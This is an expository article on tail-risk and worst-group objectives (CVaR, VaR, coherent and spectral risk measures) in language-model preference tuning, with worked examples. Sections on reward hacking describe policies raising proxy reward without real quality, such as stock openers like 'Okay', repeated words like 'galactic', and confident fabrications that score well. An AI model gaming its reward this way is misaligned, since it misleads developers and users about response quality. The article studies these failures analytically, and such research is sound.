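# Tail-Risk and Worst-Group Objectives in Preference Tuning: CVaR, Subgroups and Reward Hacking

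## What preference tuning optimises and what an average hides

Preference tuning trains a language model toward the responses that people prefer. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text from the internet, and usually after instruction tuning, in which it learns to answer questions by imitating examples. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference tuning as one of three parts of modern post-training, along with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers still rely on human preferences for tone, tact and the handling of dangerous requests, because programs mostly can't check these as they can check mathematics and code.

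Preference tuning usually maximises the average of a score chosen to represent response quality, taken over many prompts and responses. This average can rise while one response in a hundred becomes dangerous, or while speakers of one language get steadily worse answers. Some newer methods modify the standard objective to focus training on those bad outcomes. A tail objective such as conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst fraction of outcomes, and a worst-group objective uses the result of whichever group currently does worst.

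### From human comparisons to a reward

Researchers treat the language model as a policy that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The user sees one response drawn from this distribution, and some of the possible responses may be both rare and bad.

To steer the policy, developers need to know which responses are good. People struggle to write down what makes a response good but can compare two fairly easily, so annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and the later open model Tülu 3 used about a million pairs.

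The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

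Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The model is a neural network, often a language model that outputs a single number. They minimise $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$, averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the other one and $\phi$ the network's weights. The model's output is the proxy reward. The true reward, which is how good the response is by the standard the designers care about, never appears in training. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

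Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, a known result that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) restates. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. It also doesn't change which policy maximises average reward, because it shifts the mean by the same amount for every policy. But it can change which responses count as the worst 5% when a tail objective ranks responses from different prompts against each other.

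### The average that training maximises

With the reward model frozen, developers train the policy on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the mean proxy reward over prompts from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and responses from the policy. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ it started from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it move further to increase reward. Rafailov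 and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

If the policy could represent any distribution, the exact solution would make $\pi(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$. Each prompt would then have its own optimum, independent of the others. Conflicts between prompts, or between groups of users, arise because one network with one set of weights has to serve them all. The exact solution also never reduces a bad response's probability to zero. It makes responses with a low proxy reward less likely and those with a high proxy reward more likely, even if they are bad.

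Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges that solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward of a response is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. Developers substitute this expression for $r_\phi$ in the reward model's loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The loss is still an average, now over comparison pairs, so a group of annotators that supplies few pairs has little weight in it.

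### Safe RLHF constrains an average too

A single reward combines helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. For example, the most complete answer to a question about how to become a serial killer is also the most harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. Annotators ranked each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. The team used these labels to fit a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, with $C$ designed to be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

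The goal they first wrote down was strict: maximise expected reward subject to $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every response the policy might give. Reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee anything about every possible response, so they relaxed the constraint to an expectation:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

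Designers raise $d$ to require a lower mean cost, and the reward still includes the KL penalty. A multiplier on the cost enforces the constraint by growing while the mean cost is too high and shrinking once it is low enough.

Under the relaxed constraint, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) names this "safety compensation" and illustrates it with two responses, one with a cost of −10 and the other with a cost of +5. The mean is −2.5, so the constraint holds even though the second response is unsafe. Adding another response with a cost of +5 would raise the mean to 0, which still satisfies the constraint.

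They also produced the effect in training. They started with a model whose mean cost was already below the threshold, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe, meaning that the cost model gave them a positive score. Further training under the expected-cost constraint did not make the model safer, because the constraint was already satisfied. When they instead penalised every positive cost and gave no credit for negative ones, the number of unsafe responses fell. The result shows that negative costs offset positive ones in the cost model's scores, but it does not show how many of the unsafe responses a person would have judged harmful.

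Work on tail objectives starts from the same objection to averages. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) argue that a constraint on an expectation lets the scores of good outputs offset those of bad ones. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that the mean is a single statistic of the cost distribution and guarantees nothing about its tail, which contains rare and severe harms such as a leak of private data.

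Some methods in the literature use rewards and others use costs or losses, which can be converted to rewards by changing the sign. From here on, high reward is good, so the bad tail is the lower one. When a method uses costs or losses, the bad tail is the upper one.

Here are two invented policies, with their proxy rewards:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of responses | 0.80 | 0.90 |
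| Remaining 1% of responses | 0.80 | −9.10 |
| Mean reward | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.80 | −1.10 |

Ignoring the KL penalty, an average-reward objective gives A and B the same score. If B's ordinary responses improved from 0.90 to 0.91, B would score higher, even though the disastrous 1% of its responses had not changed.

That 1% might be scattered over all prompts, so that anyone gets a terrible response about one time in a hundred. Or it could be every response to prompts in one small language, so that its speakers get −9.10 each time and B is the better model for everyone else. The table would be the same in both cases. The mean of the worst 5% shows that B has a problem, but not which users are affected. A separate mean for each language would show that the problem falls on one group, but only if someone thought to split the data by language.

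### Failures that the average hides and failures that the proxy misses

Policy B's failures can fairly be called "averaged-out failures" because they are visible in the individual scores but not in the mean. The reward model gave those responses −9.10, so anyone who sorts the scores will find them at the bottom.

Other failures stay hidden however the scores are sorted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model compresses many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number, so very different responses can get the same score. Its example is a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument that score equally. Suppose that policy B's bad 1% were fluent, confident fabrications of this sort, and that the reward model gave them 0.90 like the rest. Every row of B's column would then read 0.90, and B would look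 like the better policy on every measure in the table. Such mis-scored failures can appear anywhere in the ranking, including at the very top.

A tail objective selects the worst responses by their proxy reward, so it acts directly only on failures that receive low rewards but are hidden by the average. A confident fabrication with a high proxy reward of 0.90 is not in the tail, and no choice of risk measure will put it there. Worst-group objectives add group labels as outside information, but they still need a measure of how well each group is doing. If that measure is the same reward model, a group whose bad answers score well will appear to be doing well.

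A policy that learns to avoid low-scoring insults may also stop producing some insults that the reward model failed to penalise, but that depends on how the training generalises, and nothing in the objective ensures it. A method can remove every low-scoring failure that the average hid and still leave the mis-scored failures unchanged, or make them more frequent. This distinction therefore affects most later decisions, from the choice of risk measure to the check after training.

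### Reward hacking

Mis-scored failures matter more because optimisation can make rare ones common. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that if the policy may be any probability distribution over actions, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Less trivial exceptions exist for a finite set of policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a threshold that is easier to apply, counting a policy as hacking when optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the base policy had.

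Both definitions compare expected values. A policy whose true reward rises on average but collapses on 1% of prompts would pass the base-policy test, so both the definition and the dashboard can miss hacking confined to a tail.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model for 200 steps to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. They used MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental health conversations, as a stand-in for the true reward. The reward model's score rose throughout, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, with the largest drop in communication quality. Meanwhile, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%.

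The counselling data and reward model are private, so that half of the study is hard for outsiders to check. The other half used the prompts and reward model of LitBench, an existing resource for creative writing, and had a similar result. The outside benchmark score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These figures measure the fall from the best checkpoint, so they do not by themselves show whether the final policy was worse than the starting model, which is the test that *Correlated Proxies* would apply.

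This failure is common across replies, though each reply can look fine on its own. Baldo and colleagues note that opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless but becomes a problem when most replies do it. A reward model that scores one response at a time cannot detect the repetition. If the habit raises a reply's score, the lowest-ranked replies will tend to be those that still lack it, and a tail objective built on the same reward model would concentrate training on them.

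## Choosing a risk measure by its axioms and representations

A risk measure turns a distribution of outcomes into one number that reflects how bad the bad outcomes are. The two best-known measures come from finance, where banks and regulators use them to decide how much capital banks should hold against losses.

Let $Z$ be the reward of a response. It is random because it depends on which prompt arrives and which response the policy samples. At risk level $\alpha$, the value at risk (VaR) is the quantile that marks off the worst $\alpha$ of outcomes, and CVaR is the average over those outcomes:

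$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

Finance writers usually state a confidence level instead, so their "95% VaR" has $\alpha = 0.05$. They also use other names for CVaR, including expected shortfall and average value at risk.

Policy B from the previous section gets a reward of 0.90 on 99% of responses and −9.10 on the other 1%, while policy A always gets 0.80. At $\alpha = 0.05$, VaR is 0.90 for B and 0.80 for A, so it ranks B higher. B's VaR would still be 0.90 if the worst 1% of its responses scored −1,000. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) calls this a very serious shortcoming, because VaR can't distinguish losses slightly beyond the threshold from overwhelming ones. CVaR is −1.10 for B and 0.80 for A, so it ranks A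 higher.

Many papers define CVaR more simply, as the mean of all outcomes at or below VaR. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions, but ties can make the simple one badly wrong. Every outcome of policy B is at or below 0.90, so the simple definition returns the overall mean, 0.80, which again hides the disasters. Counting only outcomes strictly below 0.90 gives −9.10, which is too low for a 5% tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev instead average over exactly 5% of the probability, made up of the disastrous 1% and 4 percentage points from the responses tied at 0.90.

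Ties are common because a judge may grade responses from 1 to 10 and a classifier may output only "safe" or "unsafe". Finite samples need the same care because the tail may include a fraction of a response. In a batch of 64, the worst 5% is 3.2 responses, or the lowest three plus one-fifth of the fourth-lowest.

### The four coherence axioms

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. These axioms are easiest to read in terms of losses, so let $L = -Z$ be the loss and $\rho(L)$ its risk, where higher values are worse. For CVaR, the risk is $\rho(L) = -\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(-L)$, so a policy that maximises the CVaR of its reward minimises this risk.

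Monotonicity requires that a loss which is never larger has no larger risk:

$$L_1 \le L_2 \text{ in every case} \;\Rightarrow\; \rho(L_1) \le \rho(L_2)$$

If one policy does at least as well as another in every case, the monotonicity axiom forbids a risk measure from rating it as riskier. A case here is one prompt together with the random numbers that determine the sampled response. One popular measure, the mean loss plus the standard deviation, violates this axiom because unusually good results also increase the standard deviation. Suppose one policy always has a loss of 0, and another has a loss of 0 on 90% of responses and −10 on the other 10%. The second policy is never worse, but its mean loss is −1 and its standard deviation is 3, so the measure gives it a risk of 2, compared with 0 for the first.

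Translation invariance requires a constant loss to add exactly itself to the risk:

$$\rho(L + c) = \rho(L) + c$$

The zero point of the reward scale therefore doesn't affect comparisons between policies. The axiom covers adding the same constant to every reward, but not adding a different constant for each prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model leaves those per-prompt constants undetermined.

Positive homogeneity requires risk to scale with the loss:

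$$\rho(\lambda L) = \lambda\,\rho(L) \quad \text{for } \lambda \ge 0$$

If developers report scores out of 100 instead of out of 1, every risk is multiplied by 100 and the ranking of policies stays the same. The scale still matters in training with a KL penalty, because multiplying all rewards by 100 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 100.

Subadditivity requires the risk of a total to be no larger than the sum of the separate risks:

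$$\rho(L_1 + L_2) \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2)$$

For a language model, $L_1$ might be the harm from leaked private data in a response and $L_2$ the harm from insults in the same response. They could also be the losses in two turns of a conversation. Under a subadditive measure, if one team keeps the privacy risk below 10 and another keeps the insult risk below 10, the risk of $L_1 + L_2$ is below 20, whatever the statistical dependence between the two harms.

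### How VaR fails

VaR satisfies the other three axioms but not subadditivity. Suppose that 4% of responses leak private data and, independently, 4% contain an insult. Each failure adds 100 to the loss. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the VaR of each loss is 0, because 96% of responses don't have that failure. But the chance that a response has at least one of them is $1 - 0.96^2 = 7.84\%$, which is more than 5%, so the VaR of the total is 100. A developer who checked each failure separately would report zero risk for both.

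The worst 5% of outcomes for either failure alone consists of 4% that cost 100 and 1% that cost nothing, so each CVaR is $0.04 \times 100 / 0.05 = 80$. For the total, 0.16% of responses have both failures and cost 200, and 7.68% have exactly one and cost 100. The worst 5% therefore contains all of the responses with two failures and 4.84% with one:

$$\frac{0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100}{0.05} = 103.2$$

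This is well below the sum of the separate CVaRs, 160.

| Measure of loss at the 95% level | Privacy leak | Insult | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR | 80 | 80 | 103.2 |
| Mean of losses at or above VaR | 4 | 4 | 102.0 |

The last row uses the simple definition of CVaR, which also fails because 4 plus 4 is far less than 102. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR is coherent when it splits ties, and note that many users of the simple version don't seem to know that version is not coherent.

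VaR is subadditive for jointly normal losses at any risk level up to one half, as Föllmer and Weber (2015) note in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*. But rare, severe failures produce lumpy distributions, like the one in the example. On such distributions, VaR also jumps as the risk level changes. If an auditor tightened $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.039, the VaR of each failure would jump from 0 to 100, while its CVaR would rise continuously from 80 to 100.

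### The Rockafellar-Uryasev form

The definition of CVaR seems to require finding the quantile before averaging the outcomes below it. Rockafellar and Uryasev had earlier found a formula that does both at once, which in terms of rewards is:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\; \Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\eta$ is a threshold, and $(\eta - Z)_+$ is the amount by which a reward falls short of it, or zero if it doesn't.

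To see why this works, raise $\eta$ slightly. The first term grows by the same amount, and the average shortfall grows in proportion to the share of outcomes below $\eta$. The slope of the expression is therefore $1 - P(Z < \eta)/\alpha$. It is positive while less than $\alpha$ of the outcomes lie below the threshold and negative once more than $\alpha$ do, so the maximum is at the $\alpha$-quantile $q$. Substituting $q$ and rearranging gives

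$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,\mathbf{1}\{Z < q\}\big] + \big(\alpha - P(Z < q)\big)\,q\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{Z<q\}$ is 1 for outcomes below $q$ and 0 for the others. This sums the outcomes strictly below $q$, fills the rest of the tail with outcomes equal to $q$ and divides by $\alpha$, which is CVaR with the ties split correctly.

For policy B, a threshold of 0.90 gives $0.90 - (0.01 \times 10)/0.05 = -1.10$. A threshold of 0 gives −1.82 and a threshold of 1 gives −3.00. A wrong threshold always underestimates CVaR if the expectation is exact.

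Developers can estimate the expectation from samples and adjust the policy and the threshold $\eta$ together. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small network that predicts $\eta$ from the prompt and the risk level. The paper uses the simple definition of CVaR, but its training formula handles ties correctly.

For a fixed policy, the expression has no false peaks as the threshold $\eta$ varies. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, show that joint optimisation can introduce them, because the policy is then re-optimised for each threshold under a KL penalty. They study image generators, but their argument uses only the KL penalty and the distribution of costs. Their bound on the severity of this problem grows with $1/\alpha^2$, so finding the best threshold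 may become harder as the tail fraction $\alpha$ shrinks.

### The dual form and the risk envelope

CVaR is also the worst average that an adversary could produce by changing how often outcomes occur. The adversary gives each outcome a weight $w$, which can't exceed $1/\alpha$, and the weights must average 1:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[wZ] \;:\; 0 \le w \le 1/\alpha,\; \mathbb{E}[w] = 1\big\}$$

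The adversary's best strategy is to put the full weight of $1/\alpha$ on the worst outcomes until the budget runs out, which happens after exactly $\alpha$ of the probability. That gives CVaR. The Rockafellar-Uryasev form shows that no permitted weighting can do worse, since for any such $w$ and any $\eta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[wZ] = \eta - \mathbb{E}[w(\eta - Z)] \;\ge\; \eta - \mathbb{E}[w(\eta - Z)_+] \;\ge\; \eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(\eta - Z)_+]$$

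The equality holds because the weights average 1, and the last inequality holds because no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$. The right-hand side equals CVaR at the best $\eta$.

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the adversary can make any outcome up to 20 times as common. For policy B, the disastrous 1% of outcomes becomes 20% of the reweighted distribution, and its mean is $0.20 \times (-9.10) + 0.80 \times 0.90 = -1.10$. The same factor of 20 multiplies any labelling error that puts a response in the tail.

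The risk envelope is the set of distributions the adversary can choose from. Föllmer and Weber explain that, under mild continuity conditions, every coherent risk measure is the worst expected loss over some such set. Conversely, the worst expected loss over any such set is a coherent risk measure. An expectation under a single distribution satisfies all four axioms, and monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity still hold when we take the worst case over a set. Subadditivity holds because the adversary must choose one distribution for the combined loss $L_1 + L_2$, but can choose a different one for each loss separately.

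Choosing a coherent measure therefore amounts to choosing which shifts in the frequency of outcomes the policy should withstand. This is more practical than deciding whether to accept an axiom, because a developer may have some idea of how much users' prompts after release will differ from those in the training set.

### Worst-group means are coherent too

Suppose that each outcome belongs to one of $K$ groups, and let $\mathbb{E}_g$ be the average within group $g$. The worst-group mean loss is

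$$\rho(L) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_g[L] = \max_{q}\; \sum_{g=1}^{K} q_g\, \mathbb{E}_g[L]$$

where $q$ ranges over all ways of dividing a total weight of 1 among the groups. The two maxima agree because a weighted average of group means can't exceed the largest of them. The right-hand side is a worst expectation over a set of distributions, so the measure is coherent, and its risk envelope consists of all mixtures of the groups.

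CVaR and the worst-group mean thus differ only in what the adversary may do. Under CVaR, the adversary can increase the weight on any individual outcome, regardless of its group, by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. Under the worst-group mean, it can put all the weight on one group, however small, but can't change the frequencies within that group, so rare disasters there are still averaged with the group's other outcomes.

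For policy B, the worst-group mean over languages is −9.10 if the disasters all occur in one small language and 0.80 if they are spread evenly, while CVaR is −1.10 either way.

### A bound for groups nobody named

The dual form also gives CVaR a use in protecting groups without any labels. Take any group $G$ whose share of outcomes, $p$, is at least $\alpha$. Give each outcome in the group the weight $1/p$ and every other outcome the weight 0. These weights average 1, and none exceeds $1/\alpha$ because $p \ge \alpha$. The adversary could therefore have chosen them, and so

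$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid G] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{p}\mathbf{1}_G\, Z\big] \;\ge\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)$$

Every group with a share of at least $\alpha$ has a mean reward of at least CVaR. The proof does not use group labels, so the bound also covers groups that nobody has named, such as speakers of a dialect who ask about medication. The bound requires CVaR to be computed over all prompts and responses pooled.

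Smaller groups get a weaker guarantee. If no reward exceeds $M$, the adversary can fill the rest of the tail with outcomes worth at most $M$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid G] \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) - (\alpha - p)M}{p} \quad \text{for } p < \alpha$$

For policy B, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $M = 0.90$, any group with a 5% share has a mean of at least −1.10. A group with a 2% share could have a mean as low as −4.10, and a group with a 1% share could get only disasters.

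The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose every user gets a reward of −1 on 5% of responses and 1 on the rest. CVaR at the 5% level is −1, but every group of users has a mean of 0.90. The worst responses are spread evenly across users, so a policy trained on CVaR may give up average quality to protect a group of users that doesn't exist. Where reliable group labels exist, using the worst-group mean avoids this problem.

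### Spectral measures

CVaR gives equal weight to every outcome in the worst $\alpha$ and none to the rest. Spectral risk measures, which Carlo Acerbi introduced, allow a more gradual weighting. In terms of rewards, they have the form

$$S_w(Z) = \int_0^1 w(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

where the weight function $w$ is non-negative, integrates to 1 and never increases with $u$, so that a worse quantile never gets less weight than a better one. Chittepu and colleagues use the equivalent version for costs in their work on stochastic dominance. They suggest that a medical deployment could put almost all of the weight on the tail, while a general assistant could use a flatter function.

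The Wang distortion, from insurance pricing, is a smooth example. It replaces each cumulative probability $u$ with $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(u) + \lambda)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\lambda > 0$ sets the degree of caution. Differentiating gives the weight function

$$w(u) = \exp\!\big(-\lambda\,\Phi^{-1}(u) - \lambda^2/2\big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the weight is about 6.2 at the 1st percentile, 3.1 at the 5th, 0.6 at the median and 0.1 at the 95th. For normally distributed rewards, the result is the mean minus $\lambda$ standard deviations. Unlike that formula, it satisfies monotonicity for every distribution.

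Föllmer and Weber also describe the expected reward of the worst of $n$ independent draws, a measure that is easy to interpret for a language model. With $n = 20$, it corresponds to a user who asks 20 questions and remembers the worst answer.

| Measure | Weight at quantile $u$ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| VaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | all at $u = 0.05$ | 0.80 | 0.90 |
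| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 20 up to 0.05, then 0 | 0.80 | −1.10 |
| Half mean, half CVaR | 10.5 up to 0.05, then 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| Wang, $\lambda = 1$ | $\exp(-\Phi^{-1}(u) - 0.5)$ | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| Worst of 20 draws | $20(1-u)^{19}$ | 0.80 | −0.92 |

VaR is the only row that isn't a spectral measure. It puts all its weight at one quantile and none on the worse ones.

If a policy were trained on CVaR alone, only the KL penalty would keep ordinary answers good, because every response above the 5% quantile could deteriorate to that quantile without changing CVaR. Mixing in the mean fixes this, and Liang and Yu optimise such a mixture. Unlike CVaR, however, the mixture is not a lower bound on the mean of every group with at least a 5% share. Its value for policy B is −0.15, while a group with a 5% share could have a mean of −1.10. Developers who train on a mixture should therefore still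 report CVaR separately.

### Kusuoka's theorem

CVaR has a special place among these measures. A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the distribution of outcomes, as all the measures in the table do. Kusuoka proved that every law-invariant coherent measure is a worst case over mixtures of CVaRs at different levels. In terms of rewards,

$$-\rho(-Z) = \inf_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \int_{(0,1]} \mathrm{CVaR}_s(Z)\,\mu(ds)$$

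where each $\mu$ is a way of distributing weight over risk levels $s$, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of them. The theorem assumes an underlying probability space that one can divide as finely as one likes.

A spectral measure is the case with only one mixture. The weight function of CVaR at level $s$ is a block of height $1/s$ from 0 to $s$. Stacking blocks of different widths, all starting at 0, produces a step function that never increases, and enough blocks can approximate any permitted weight function. For example, the mixture of half mean and half CVaR at level 0.05 stacks a block of height 0.5 across the whole range and one of height 10 over the first 5%.

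The theorem implies that if one policy has at least as high a CVaR as another at every level from 0 to 1, every law-invariant coherent measure ranks it at least as high. Policy B's CVaR at level $s$ is $0.90 - 0.1/s$ when $s$ is at least 0.01, and −9.10 below that. This never exceeds policy A's 0.80 and equals it only at $s = 1$, where CVaR is the mean. So nobody who accepts the four axioms and looks only at the distribution of rewards can prefer B. Publishing the whole CVaR curve would let each reader apply their own law-invariant coherent measure. The worst-group mean needs a separate report because it isn't law-invariant.

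### Should harms obey subadditivity?

Subadditivity is useful in practice because it lets limits on separate losses add up to a limit on the risk of their sum, $L_1 + L_2$. When harms compound, the total harm is larger than that sum. For example, a response that reveals someone's address and also incites violence against them may be much worse than the two harms added together. This doesn't contradict subadditivity, and a designer can add a third loss for the interaction and keep a coherent measure. But dividing the work between a privacy team and a violence team no longer controls the total, because both teams could meet their limits while nobody was responsible for the combination.

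Another objection, from statisticians, is that changing a few extreme scores can move CVaR without limit, whereas VaR hardly moves. If the reward model mistakenly scored policy B's disasters at −100 instead of −9.10, CVaR would fall from −1.10 to −19.28 and VaR would remain 0.90. Föllmer and Weber describe a trade-off between robustness to extreme scores and the convexity that subadditivity brings, and report that Kou and Peng proposed returning to VaR to keep the robustness. That seems the wrong choice for rare harms, because a measure that is unaffected by false disasters in the far tail is also unaffected by real ones. Developers can also limit the damage from mistaken scores by clipping them.

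A third difficulty arises when a company sends each user at random to one of two models. Suppose the company accepts any model whose CVaR at the 5% level is at least 0. Model P always has a reward of 0, so it passes. Model Q has a reward of −1 on 4% of responses and 4 on the rest, and it also passes, because $(0.04 \times (-1) + 0.01 \times 4)/0.05 = 0$. If half of the traffic goes to each, the worst 5% of responses consists of 2% at −1 and 3% at 0, so the combined service has a CVaR of −0.4 and fails the test that both models pass.

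Föllmer and Weber show more generally that the distributions CVaR accepts don't form a convex set. Subadditivity doesn't prevent this, because it concerns adding the losses in each case, not drawing at random between two distributions. Anyone who deploys a mixture of models should therefore measure the mixture's risk directly.

### Should harms obey positive homogeneity?

Föllmer and Weber are sceptical of positive homogeneity. Under a coherent measure, an acceptable position (one with a risk of at most 0) remains acceptable when multiplied by a million. They call this questionable in finance, and it is at least as questionable for harms. An error that injures a thousand people at once may be more than a thousand times as bad as one that injures a single person, for example if it overwhelms the local hospitals.

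They prefer the wider class of convex risk measures, which drops positive homogeneity and replaces subadditivity with a weaker condition:

$$\rho\big(tL_1 + (1-t)L_2\big) \le t\,\rho(L_1) + (1-t)\,\rho(L_2) \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le 1$$

A convex measure can grow faster than the loss. The standard example is the entropic risk measure, $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$, where a larger $\gamma$ means more risk aversion. Its adversary can choose any distribution, but a penalty of $1/\gamma$ times the KL divergence from the original distribution is subtracted from the expected loss.

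With $\gamma = 0.1$, a 10% chance of losing 10 has an entropic risk of about 1.6, which is lower than the risk of 2 for a certain loss of 2. If every loss becomes ten times larger, the gamble has a risk of about 77 and the certain loss a risk of 20, so the preference reverses.

This reversal is reasonable if the harms really are ten times as severe, since that justifies more caution, but it is a mistake if someone has only changed the units of the reward model. Reward-model scores have no natural unit of harm, which favours positive homogeneity in preference tuning today. Losses measured in injuries or money would favour a convex measure.

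### The argument from decision theory

In classical expected utility theory, a decision maker who dislikes risk assigns steeply lower utility to worse outcomes and then takes the average. On this view, tail measures are unnecessary; if a score of −9.10 understates how bad a disaster is, designers should lower the score and maximise the mean.

Ranking the two models above by CVaR also violates the classical axioms. Under those axioms, someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either option and a random draw between them. P and Q have the same CVaR, but a random draw between them has a worse CVaR than either.

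Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that when the probabilities are unknown, a relaxed set of axioms leads a decision maker to maximise the worst expected utility over a set of possible distributions. Föllmer and Weber explain that this criterion is a coherent risk measure applied to utilities. The key new axiom is uncertainty aversion, a preference for hedging between two equally attractive options. For example, someone who knows nothing about a coin may be indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails, but prefer to pick the side by flipping a second coin that is known to be fair, because this guarantees an even chance of winning.

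Positive homogeneity depends on another axiom, which requires that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it after mixing both, in any proportion, with the same lottery with known odds. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini weakened this axiom in 2006 and obtained convex measures.

For preference tuning, the choice between the two theories depends on what the developers know. The case for a plain average is strong if they know how often each kind of prompt will occur and have scored severity correctly. Usually they know neither the frequencies nor whether the scores are right. Uncertainty about future prompts is a better argument for a coherent measure than a general dislike of risk. It also suggests choosing $\alpha$ by judging how much more common a difficult kind of prompt could become, instead of using 0.05 by convention.

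### Coherence does not make the reward accurate

The four axioms restrict only how a measure summarises a variable, so CVaR is coherent even when it is applied to a useless variable such as response length.

Monotonicity prevents a coherent risk measure from penalizing some kinds of reward hacking. Suppose that a stock opening phrase raises the proxy reward of every response but makes every response slightly worse for the user. A policy that adds the phrase then has a lower proxy loss in every case, so no coherent measure of that loss can rate it as riskier. Adding the phrase would improve the policy's score on mean, CVaR and worst-group objectives.

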